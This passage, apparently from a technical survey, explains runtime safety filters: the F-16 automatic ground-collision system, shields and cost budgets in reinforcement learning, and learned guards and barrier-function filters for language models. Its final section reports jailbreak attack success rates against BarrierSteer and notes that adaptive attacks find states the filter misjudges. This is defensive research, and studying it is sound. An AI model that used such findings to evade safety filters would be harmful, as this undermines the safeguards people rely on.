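The first requirement is necessary because the fallback can itself cause a fatal crash. If the navigation system fails and wrongly indicates that the aircraft is upside down, a "recovery" could roll it over and pull it into the ground. Monitors therefore check the components that the system depends on and block fly-ups when one has failed. Hobbs and colleagues also list aerial refuelling, very low speed and an excessive angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) as conditions in which fly-ups must be blocked.

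The requirement "do not interfere" ranks above preventing collisions because of how pilots had treated earlier systems. The Air Force had tried several cockpit warnings on the F-16. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react. In the 30° dive above, two seconds of reaction time adds 250 m to the height at which the warning must sound, and pilots on low-level missions often fly that low on purpose. Griffin and colleagues report that pilots learned to ignore such warnings, while disoriented or unconscious pilots missed them. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time and can wait until the pilot could no longer avoid the crash.

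The developers still had to decide how late a recovery must begin to avoid being a nuisance to pilots. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and triggered a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated its timing and their anxiety. The engineers measured each recovery by its "time available", which is zero if the aircraft would just scrape the ground. From the results they set a tolerance of 1.5 seconds. A fly-up that begins with less time available does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

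This tolerance limits how early the system may act, unlike the margins in the car examples, which limited how late. It leaves little room for errors in the terrain map or the predicted path. The developers accepted this because pilots would otherwise switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably be enough reason to do so. For low-level flying, pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety buffers, which gives less protection than the normal mode. According to Hobbs and colleagues, having an off switch made pilots trust the system more.

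The racing drivers in Oh and colleagues' study, by contrast, were happier with a smoother filter, probably because the filter acts more often in racing. A racing driver is near the limit at every corner, but few pilots will ever experience a genuine fly-up, so pilots care more that the system doesn't interfere the rest of the time.

### The service record

According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the test programme that ended in autumn 2010 recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If the fly-ups had been independent trials, this would put the failure rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence, though only for conditions like those in the tests.

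By 2016 the system was on more than 600 F-16s and had four confirmed saves. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two more, on 23 January and 16 July 2020. After the July save, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, put the total saved at 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. A later, undated count in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The system has already exceeded the Air Force's earlier forecast of 10 lives saved over the F-16's remaining service life.

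These saves are good evidence, especially where the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was seconds from the ground. But a count of saves does not show how often the system failed to act. That would require a count of ground collisions among equipped aircraft and the hours they flew. Shapiro describes a similar gap that once held up the programme. The Air Force stopped it in the 1990s based on accident data that left out flying hours. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, discovered the omission in 2003. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, and he used this to argue for installing the system.

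AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Griffin and colleagues claim that flight tests showed it would have prevented every such accident in the F-16's history in which the landing gear was up. That excludes accidents during landing, because the system must not activate then.

A pull-up may not prevent accidents with other causes. Cohen (2024), in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*, reports that investigators traced the loss of an F-16C to a partial power failure. Auto GCAS is designed to stay inactive if such a failure disables something it relies on.

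Many F-16s also went without Auto GCAS for years. Griffin and colleagues counted about 1,400 with analogue flight computers that could not run it, about 400 of them American, and proposed adding digital modules. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026. According to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), Taiwan's military then asked the US Air Force's chief of staff to speed up work on the system for the F-16V, and the Americans released new flight software for testing in July.

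### From pilots to learned controllers

Engineers hope to use the same design for aircraft flown by neural networks. In commercial aviation, a failure that breaks a strict safety requirement must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody knows how to show this for a large learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues regard run-time assurance as a near-term path to certification because the evidence can deal mostly with the switch and the fallback, though they add that some confidence in the primary controller is still needed. ASTM has published a standard for using run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft.

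Researchers are still developing these filters. A *backup control barrier function* combines the simulated fallback with the gradual limits used for cars, so the filter adjusts commands as the aircraft nears the edge instead of switching abruptly. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) gives a closed-form solution for such filters, which replaces a numerical search with a formula.

The step-by-step proof is the same for a learned controller as for a pilot, but Auto GCAS also operated in favourable conditions. Engineers know well how an F-16 responds to a roll and a pull-up, and the terrain doesn't move. The air above is nearly always free, and a fighter usually has the speed to climb into it. Hobbs and colleagues note that experimental versions for cargo aircraft and small drones consider three or more manoeuvres instead of one.

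Auto GCAS also guards against only one kind of failure, collision with the ground. A companion system for mid-air collisions chooses among nine manoeuvres, because the other aircraft moves and may be manoeuvring too. When both dangers arise at once, a pull-up away from the ground could lead into the other aircraft. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop. Separate systems are easier to verify, but something has to decide which system takes priority. One design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may cross the boundary of a no-fly zone while avoiding the ground.

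Finally, the pilot is not trying to defeat the switch. A pilot may turn Auto GCAS off, interrupt a fly-up or select the smaller buffers. The Air Force can allow this because the pilot would die in a crash. Giving an unverified program the same controls would violate Sha's condition that the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple one.

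## Reinforcement learning: shields and cost budgets

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with no knowledge of its task, unlike an F-16 pilot, who knows how to fly before Auto GCAS has to step in. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its training algorithm makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to higher reward. To find better actions, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it can't yet predict.

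Some of those actions will be dangerous, which hardly matters in a simulator. But Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect developers to train more agents directly in the real world, because good simulators are hard to build for very complex systems or for work with people. A limit that applies only after training can't prevent harm during real-world training. The goal, according to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), is for an agent such as a self-driving car to learn to avoid accidents without having any.

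Researchers limit reinforcement learning agents mainly with shields, which block individual actions, and cost budgets, which limit the harm a policy does on average.

### A shield for a water tank

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a safety filter for agents that choose among a limited number of actions. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens or closes the inlet valve every second, and it has to learn which water levels save energy because it isn't told how the heater's consumption depends on the level.

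The designer first writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step":

G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The first two lines require that the tank never run dry or overflow. The other two limit wear on the valve by requiring it to stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

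The next step is to model the tank, and the model can be rough. The valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when open and nothing when closed. People draw off 0 to 1 litre a second. The model leaves out the heater because it doesn't affect whether the tank overflows.

A program then treats the problem as a game. Each second the agent sets the valve, and an imaginary opponent picks any inflow and outflow that the model allows. The agent loses if it breaks the rule. As with the car, the program works backwards from failure. It marks the failure states as lost, then marks every state in which each valve setting could lead to a lost state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. Suppose the valve has just closed with 3 litres in the tank. The agent has not broken the rule yet, but three seconds of heavy use will empty the tank before the valve may open again, so this state is lost. The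 agent can still win from the remaining states, which form the safe set and make up most of the game's 602 states.

Finally, the program lists the actions that keep the agent in the safe set whatever the opponent does. In whole litres, for a valve that has held its position for three seconds, the list is:

| Valve now | Level | Admissible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | open |
| Closed | 2–93 | open or stay closed |
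| Closed | 94–99 | stay closed |
| Open | 1–3 | stay open |
| Open | 4–97 | close or stay open |
| Open | 98–99 | close |

Alshiekh and colleagues give the limits of 93 and 4 litres, and the others follow from the same model. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. Between the limits, the agent can experiment freely.

The shield can give the agent this list before the agent chooses an action, or check the chosen action afterwards and replace it if necessary. If the shield replaces bad actions, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

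Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule and that the shield is maximally permissive, but both results depend on the model. If the pipe really delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can make the tank overflow. Their method also counts the game as won once the environment does something the model rules out, so from then on the shield allows every action. They call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but consider it unavoidable wherever the safety of an action depends on the state.

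### The first experiments

The team tested shields in four settings on a desktop computer. Each shield whose timing they report took no more than about two seconds to compute. In two grid worlds, of 9 × 9 and 15 × 9 squares, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. The smaller grid also had bombs, on which the robot could not stay for more than two steps, and the larger one had a moving opponent. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards. Shielded robots also tended to learn faster, because they could learn from both the blocked action and its replacement.

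Without a shield, a simulated car learning to drive around a block still crashed at the end of training, but with one it never crashed. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's performance. For the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but significantly sooner with one.

These tasks were small, and the shields had unusually good models of them. The grid-world shields had an exact description of the grid. The *Seaquest* shield read the oxygen level and depth from the simulator's memory, although the agent saw only the screen. The results therefore confirm that a shield works when its information is correct, and that it need not slow learning.

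### Shields that accept some risk

This kind of shield blocks any action that might lead to failure, however small the probability. In an uncertain environment, that may rule out most actions. Probabilistic shields instead block an action only if its risk exceeds that of the safest alternative by too much. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual version does not guarantee that the overall risk stays within a set limit. If the limit is a 10% chance of failure, the shield may allow two actions that are each acceptable alone but together exceed it.

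They also prove that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive for a tolerance of this kind. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into corridor A or corridor B, each with a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the robot may crash in at most half of its runs. A policy that takes the shortcut only in A meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in B. A shield that allows both policies must allow the shortcut in both corridors, so it also allows a policy that takes the shortcut every time and always crashes. This happens because the limit applies across all possible runs, while the shield has information only about the corridor the robot is in.

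Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that start strict and then permit more action sequences, taken from a log or live operation, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. These shields were significantly more permissive than the alternatives and kept their guarantee, but they can need very large logs.

Other researchers have tried to do without a given model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates from samples how likely each action is to lead to each state, then plans for the worst probabilities consistent with the data. This is the robust margin from the car examples, applied to probabilities instead of braking strength. With more samples, the agents regained much of the reward they had lost to caution. *ProSh* (2025) instead uses a learned estimate of future cost. Its guarantee depends on that estimate's accuracy, which is a problem early in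 training, and the theory covers only environments without randomness.

Another weakness of some shields that lack a full model is that they look only a step or two ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) instead estimate whether an entire manoeuvre will end safely. On navigation tasks in a simulated city, their agents were considerably safer during training than agents with a step-by-step shield, and performed equally well.

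### A budget for harm

Designers who can't predict which actions are harmful can still count the harm that occurs and limit the total. The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Routledge describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Each step has a reward r and a separate cost c, and the designer sets a budget d:

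maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

The sums run over one episode, a complete attempt at the task, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. In Safety Gym, simulated robots press buttons, push boxes or travel to goals among hazards. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues use episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, so a robot may do something unsafe in up to 2.5% of its steps on average.

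Algorithms usually enforce the budget with the adjustable weight λ, or Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price per unit of cost and changes after each round of training:

new λ = max(0, λ + α · (measured cost − d))

Suppose the cost budget d is 25, the step size α is 0.02 and λ starts at 0. If the first round has an average cost of 75, λ rises to 1. If the next two rounds average 55 and 35, λ rises to 1.6 and then 1.8. It stops rising once the average cost falls to 25. Suppose also that a shortcut through a hazard adds 3 points of reward and 2 of cost. When λ is 1, the agent still gains a net 1 point by taking the shortcut, but when λ is 1.6, it loses 0.2.

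The adaptive penalty rises only after violations have happened. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports the effect in a four-legged robot rewarded for running in a wide circle but required to stay inside a narrower safe zone. The robot roughly kept to its cost budget until it learned to run, after about 350 training rounds, and then its costs rose faster than the penalty. Starting the penalty at 1,000 kept simpler robots within budget but could substantially reduce their reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to set. With a fixed penalty of 1, the four-legged robot incurred huge costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

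Their own algorithm, CPO, recalculates the price from scratch at every update and limits how much the policy may change at once. They prove that the cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the change in the policy, and γ, a number just below 1, makes later costs count less. ε is the largest expected change in future cost, in any single state, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee is weak unless ε is tiny. In the paper's tests, CPO nevertheless kept costs close to the limit.

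It did much worse on Safety Gym's 18 harder environments, as Ray and colleagues found. They compared CPO with two algorithms, PPO and TRPO, to which they had added an adjustable price. The figures are relative to PPO without any limit:

| Method | Reward | Excess over budget | Cost per step during all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a price | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
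| TRPO with a price | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's result to approximation errors. The two methods that penalize harm nearly met the budget by the end of training, but lost at least two thirds of the reward, and earned almost none with a four-legged robot. They also did a good deal of harm during training, at about a quarter of the unconstrained agent's rate.

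### What an average permits

Even an agent that meets its budget can have terrible episodes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes this point about budgets on expected cost. Compare an agent A that costs 0 in 99 episodes and 100 in one with an agent B that costs 1 in every episode:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes that cost 10 or more | 1% | 0% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% | 20 | 1 |
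| Highest cost | 100 | 1 |

Both agents meet a budget of 1. The difference between them may not matter if the cost is minor wear on a valve, but it matters a great deal if a cost of 100 is a serious injury.

Discounting can hide even more, because it shrinks costs that come late in an episode. In Achiam and colleagues' definition, a cost at step t counts only γ^t as much as one at the start. With γ = 0.99, an accident with a cost of 100 at step 500 counts as about 0.66, so an agent could cause one in every episode and stay within a budget of 1. Ray and colleagues avoid this by adding up costs without a discount.

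A *chance constraint* limits how often an episode may go badly:

P(total cost ≥ C) ≤ p

With C = 10 and p = 0.5%, agent A fails the constraint and agent B passes. But the result doesn't depend on how far an episode exceeds C, so it would be the same if A's bad episode cost 10,000. *Conditional value at risk* does depend on this, because it is the average cost of the worst episodes, here the worst 5%. For A it is 20, and it would rise to 2,000 if the bad episode cost 10,000. A limit on conditional value at risk is always at least as strict as the same limit on the average cost of all episodes.

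Both tolerances are harder to check than an average because they depend on rare events. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes exceed a limit, a tester needs about 300 episodes in a row without a violation.

*Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* requires each run's average cost over time to stay below a limit with probability one. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start and then costs either 0 or 2 per step forever, depending on the result. Its expected cost is 1 per step, but half of its runs break a limit of 1. The paper finds that limiting the expected cost and limiting the cost of each run lead to different policies in many nontrivial problems.

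A limit can also apply at every moment. Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, simulate a tanker truck that supplies four villages during a drought. A delivery plan can be fair on average and still leave a village without enough water for basic needs at some point, so they score how equal the distribution is in each state and set a minimum. They also allow each delivery to fall short of the most equal one available by a small tolerance, if this leads to a fairer distribution over time. Their learning algorithm is designed to avoid states below the minimum, but it does not block them as a shield would.

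### How often trained agents exceed their budgets

Recent tests still mostly judge safety by average cost. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents with seven safety methods on eight simulated tasks, for 500 million steps each. They called an agent safe if its average cost over 128 episodes was below 25. No method was best across the tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

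*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports clear failures to stay within the same budget on a simulated racing task. All three methods met the budget on the easiest level. On the next level every run exceeded it, with average costs of 45 to 133 depending on the method. On the hardest level the averages were 28, 33 and 59, although one of each method's three runs stayed within budget. None of the agents completed even one stage of the route, so exceeding the budget did not lead to good driving. They trained for only a million steps and might have improved with more.

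*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts how many episodes go over budget. It studies agents that adapt to a new task from the record of their earlier episodes, without retraining. On a task with a four-legged robot, the methods A-Lag and Safe AD exceeded their budgets in 18% and 36% of episodes, respectively. The average excess over all episodes was about 2.2 for both, because A-Lag's violations were about twice as large. With A-Lag's penalty on cost set to zero, 21% of its episodes went over budget, but the average excess fell to about 1.6. On another task, A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD but went over budget more often.

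### Choosing between them

A shield suits the water tank because engineers know how fast water can flow through the pipe, and the agent never has to cause a flood to learn to avoid one. Nobody has an equally reliable model of a four-legged robot that is still learning to walk. A budget can work there with data alone, if people can accept the falls. Ray and colleagues observe that agents trained with standard methods that use no model and don't reuse old experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them.

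Designers can also combine a filter with a cost budget. According to *Physical AI*, training with a cost limit reduces the number of unsafe actions that an agent proposes, so the filter intervenes less often. The filter can then guard against the few failures that people have modeled and will not tolerate, while the budget limits lesser harms.

Ray and colleagues expect cost functions to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a robot shouldn't hit people whatever it is building. But someone still has to decide what counts as a cost and how large each cost should be. Their experiments combine all kinds of harm into one budget, in which a step touching a fragile vase adds 1 to the total cost, as does a step colliding with a moving object. An agent that has learned to avoid vases can therefore use its whole budget on collisions.

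## Language-model agents: safety filters learned from outcomes

The shield for the water tank worked because a program could go through all 602 states of the game. Nobody can do that for an agent built on a language model, which reads its surroundings as text, such as a web page or a description of a road, and acts by writing text, such as the number of a button to click. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to act as a safety filter for such agents. It learned from simulated outcomes which situations lead to failure and how to get out of them. Jaime Fernández Fisac co-wrote both this paper and *The Safety Filter*, and the design has the same parts: a monitor, a rule for changing actions and a fallback policy.

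### When refusing does the harm

Developers call the filters on language models "guardrails". Most are classifiers that read a request or a reply and make the system refuse if the text looks dangerous. This works when someone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, because nothing more happens after the refusal. In control terms, refusing is a fallback policy, and a good one wherever doing nothing keeps the system in the safe set.

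Pandya and colleagues argue that an agent often can't rely on this. If a car is heading for an obstacle and a guardrail blocks its next steering command, the car hits the obstacle. If a shopping site is about to charge a customer for a cart that is over budget, blocking the agent's clicks lets the charge go through. The invoice agent that stops and asks has the same weakness. Holding an invoice usually does little harm, but if a direct debit is about to overdraw the account, someone has to move money in to prevent it.

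A guard for a language-model agent has to detect danger early enough to act and choose a suitable response. It also has to judge actions by their results, because a click on "buy" that is harmless with $500 in the account is harmful with only $5. Pandya and colleagues therefore define the failure set by outcomes, such as a collision or an exceeded budget, rather than by the wording of the agent's output.

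### The safety value of a shopping cart

The designer starts with a *margin function*, ℓ, which measures how far a state is from failure and is negative inside the failure set. For the car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For the shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total.

The *safety value* of a state is the quantity that Hsu and colleagues calculate on a grid for cars, the closest the agent must ever come to failure if it tries its best to avoid it:

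V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

Suppose a cart contains ten items that cost $30, $25, $20, $15, $14, $11, $10, $9, $8 and $7, or $149 in all. The budget is $50, the agent can remove five items before checkout, and only the total at checkout counts. Removing the five most expensive items leaves $45, so the safety value of this cart is 5. Each possible first click also has a value, Q, which is the best margin the agent can still achieve after it:

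| Item removed first | Lowest total still possible | Q |
|---|---|---|
| $30, $25, $20, $15 or $14 | $45 | 5 |
| $11 | $48 | 2 |
| $10 | $49 | 1 |
| $9 | $50 | 0 |
| $8 | $51 | −1 |
| $7 | $52 | −2 |

Removing the $7 item looks like progress because it lowers the total. In fact it makes failure certain, with four clicks still to go.

The filter uses only these numbers. The monitor looks up Q for the click the agent proposes. If Q is above zero, the filter allows the click. Otherwise it substitutes the fallback, the click with the highest Q. With exact values, this filter is maximally permissive except for ties at zero. It lets the agent remove the $10 item first, which is odd but harmless.

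The agent observes only the text of the page and its own recent history, not the true state, so the filter assigns the value to the language model's internal encoding of that text, called the *latent state*. If the page leaves out a delivery fee, a cart within budget and a cart over budget can look identical. A strict filter would require every real state that fits the text to be safe. Pandya and colleagues mention this version but use a single estimate of the state.

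### Training on simulated outcomes

Nobody can fill in such a table for every web page, so a language model has to learn to estimate the values. The team started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, and trained a small set of added weights. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) by how likely it is. The training turns these scores into estimates of Q. If "C" stands for steering left, the score for "C" becomes an estimate of how close the car will come to a crash if it steers left now and the guard acts as safely as possible from then on.

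The model learns by reinforcement learning, with the margin in place of a reward. After each action, the simulator returns the new margin ℓ′. The training algorithm then moves Q for that action towards

(1 − γ)·ℓ′ + γ·min(ℓ′, best Q′)

where best Q′ is the model's current estimate for the best next action and γ is 0.99. Suppose the car is 12 m from an obstacle after its move, but the best estimate from there is −3. The smaller number is −3, so the target is 0.12 − 2.97 = −2.85. In this way a crash lowers the value of the action just before it, then of the action before that, and so on. The algorithm works backwards from failure, as dynamic programming does, but only through situations that came up in the simulator. The small share given to the present margin makes the estimates settle.

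Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and a model trained to improve its safety score soon writes gibberish if it can choose any of them. The team therefore allowed only the most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the original model's probability. Training took 66 hours for driving and 150 hours for shopping, each on a single graphics card. The trained guard can filter other language models without access to their weights or training data.

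### Results on a driving track

The simulated track is 60 m wide and has two round obstacles, each 20 m across. The car moves at a constant 10 m/s and has a turning radius of 12 m. Every half second, the guard receives a short text giving the positions of the car and obstacles, and outputs one letter for right, straight or left. Pandya and colleagues chose this problem because a conventional program with exact positions can find nearly the best possible filter for comparison. They say they are not proposing that language models should drive cars.

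In the first test, each guard steered the car alone:

| Guard | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard with full knowledge of the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained guard (ReGuard) | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The trained guard did about eight percentage points worse because it had to work from text instead of exact positions. The guard with full knowledge also failed in 13.2% of runs, probably in part because some runs began where no steering could prevent a crash.

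The comparison with the other language models is less even. The team instructed those models to act as safety filters but didn't train them for the task, while the trained guard had practised for 66 hours on the same track, with the two obstacles in the same places. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the other models date from 2024. Much stronger models have appeared since, and even GPT-5 might have done better with more time to think. The results are good evidence that training on outcomes works, but they don't show much about how well a current model would do from instructions alone.

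For driving, the team changed the training formula so that the value depended on reaching the far end of the track as well as on avoiding a crash. The paper credits this change for the trained guard's high success rate. A guard trained only to avoid crashes could have driven in circles in an open part of the track and never failed.

### An overconfident monitor

The monitor predicts whether the guard's own fallback could still save the car after a proposed action. Its predictions were correct for 99% of the actions where the fallback could save the car, but for only 56% of those where it could not (the true-negative rate). It would have let the other 44% of these unrecoverable actions through.

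This weakness is surprising because the guard's values agreed almost perfectly with those of the guard with full information. The paper attributes it to a difference in skill between the two guards. The monitor predicted quite accurately what the best possible driver could recover from, but its own fallback was less skilled than that driver, so the monitor often overestimated the fallback's ability to recover.

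Hsu and colleagues' safety proof holds only if the filter never allows an action after which its fallback would fail. This monitor often broke that condition, so the proof doesn't cover it. Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, but note that statistical methods could add one after training. Designers could also set the threshold above zero, which is another form of robust margin. The filter would then intervene earlier, but also block more safe actions.

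### Why a one-step check comes too late

Suppose the car is driving straight at the middle of an obstacle. If it turns as sharply as it can, it follows a circle with a radius of 12 m. It misses the obstacle only if it starts the turn at least

√(22² − 12²) − 10 ≈ 8.4 m

from the obstacle's edge. Here 22 is the turning radius plus the obstacle's radius of 10 m.

The car travels 5 m between decisions, so a classifier that predicts only whether the next step will end in a crash gives no warning until the car is within 5 m. Between 5 m and 8.4 m, the car is certain to crash, but the classifier still labels it safe.

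The team tested a classifier of this kind, using the design of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard. They trained it on 200,000 simulated driving decisions, each labelled by whether the next step led to failure. They then used it to protect three language models that drove the car, and compared it with the trained guard, which now intervened only when its monitor predicted failure.

The trained guard gave the highest success rate with all three models. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm, and a real car can't stop that way. The classifier's success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected models. The team also combined the classifier with a separately trained recovery policy, which reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone. This hardly helped, because the classifier handed over control too late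 for the policy to recover.

Auto GCAS on the F-16 avoids this problem by simulating the whole recovery before each decision. The trained guard has no such simulation at run time and depends on what it learned in training.

### Shopping carts and a simulated driver

In the shopping experiment, the agent had to bring a cart of up to ten items under a $50 budget by removing no more than five. The trained guard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%), and the guard's base model without the extra training succeeded with five (62.5%). With so few carts, a success rate of 87.5% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. In the run the paper shows, GPT-4o removed the same five items as the trained guard, starting with the most expensive. Pandya and colleagues suggest that large models may already handle tasks that are common in public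 web data.

In another experiment, the guard could only advise the driver, which was also a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. One version of the driver had no particular instructions about advice. The other followed advice only if it sounded very urgent, and otherwise did something different. The team gave the guard the correct steering choice, so the experiment tested only whether the guard could persuade the driver.

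| Driver | Success alone | Success with guard | Failure alone | Failure with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

The guard intervened in 62% and 72% of steps, respectively. With the second driver, it stressed the danger of the obstacle and wrote the recommended action in capital letters. The emphasis was useful because the danger was real. But the margin function measures only distance, so training on it does not penalize inaccurate warnings. A person who gets too many urgent warnings may also start to ignore them, as F-16 pilots did.

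### A simulator and a fixed specification

Pandya and colleagues concede that their method needs a simulator that reliably reports whether an outcome was safe, and that many kinds of agent work lack one. A simulated shop can total a cart, but it's hard to simulate whether an email will lose a client. The guard also learns only one specification. If it was trained on a $50 budget and the customer raises the limit to $80, the developers must retrain it.

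When engineers have a model of the machine, they do not have to fix the specification in advance. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which a user describes in plain language how a car should drive and how much risk is acceptable. A language model turns this description into a formal safe set. A conventional controller then keeps the car safe, using a model of the vehicle and a running estimate of uncertain quantities such as road grip.

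The controller applies a barrier condition like the one for cars, but to a probability instead of a distance. Let Ψ be the probability that the car stays in the safe set over a chosen period, and suppose the user accepts a 5% risk, so Ψ must be at least 0.95. If Ψ is now 0.97, the margin is 0.02. If the controller is set to let one step use up half the margin, the next action can lower the expected value of Ψ to 0.96 at the lowest. If every step meets this condition, the expected value of Ψ never falls below 0.95.

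Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulated lane-keeping on slippery roads. The language model stays outside the fast control loop, as Du and Chan recommend, and can revise the safe set when driving data suggest that an instruction was wrong. Until then, the controller enforces whatever set the language model wrote, even if that set doesn't match what the user meant.

### Barrier functions on text

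The consequences of text are usually even harder to simulate, because the same paragraph may do harm weeks later or never. Several groups therefore apply barrier functions to the text itself and use a classifier's score in place of a measured outcome.

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The safe set contains every text that a classifier scores at zero or above. For a process that moves in steps, the barrier condition becomes

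h(next) ≥ (1 − α)·h(now)

where h is the score. If the score is 0.4 and α is 0.5, the next token may lower it to 0.2 but no further, so the filter has to reject any token that would lower it more. The experiments used Llama 3 to write and a smaller language model, RoBERTa, to score. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, present the filter as an add-on that requires no retraining of the language model.

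Other methods intervene inside the language model, which represents text as long lists of numbers. In many neural networks, each layer adds a small change to the numbers it receives. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* that this closely resembles how a computer solves a differential equation in small steps. Control theorists can therefore treat the layers as moments in time and the numbers as a changing state. Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) use such a model in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* and let the controller change only the first token. They prove that any scoring function that meets mild conditions then works as a barrier function.

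For cars, by contrast, finding a barrier function was the hard part, mainly because braking force is limited. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) build on the same model in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* and place no limit on how strongly the controller may act. They say that with a limit, the filter might find no permitted correction, and they do not claim the guarantee in that case.

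### BarrierSteer

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiments. In its method, BarrierSteer, the state is the language model's hidden state, which is the list of numbers at one layer. The action is a correction to these numbers, and the safe set contains the hidden states that a small neural network scores at zero or above.

They trained this classifier on replies that people or other classifiers had labelled safe or unsafe. Each label applied to the whole reply, so every token of an unsafe reply, including any harmless opening words, counted as an unsafe example. When a new token would break the barrier condition, the filter makes the smallest correction that restores it, as the car's filter does with acceleration. The correction has a simple formula and takes about 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 milliseconds for the closest earlier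 method.

The team attacked four language models with prompts designed to get harmful replies. The standard test used new topics but types of attack that had appeared in training. A separate "adaptive" attack, not used in training, searched for prompts that defeat the protected model.

| Model | Standard attacks, unprotected | Standard attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, unprotected | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
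|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the standard attacks, but on three of the four models it stopped far fewer of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attackers look for states that the barrier function gets wrong, a problem that a car's barrier function doesn't face because obstacles such as stalled lorries aren't adversaries.

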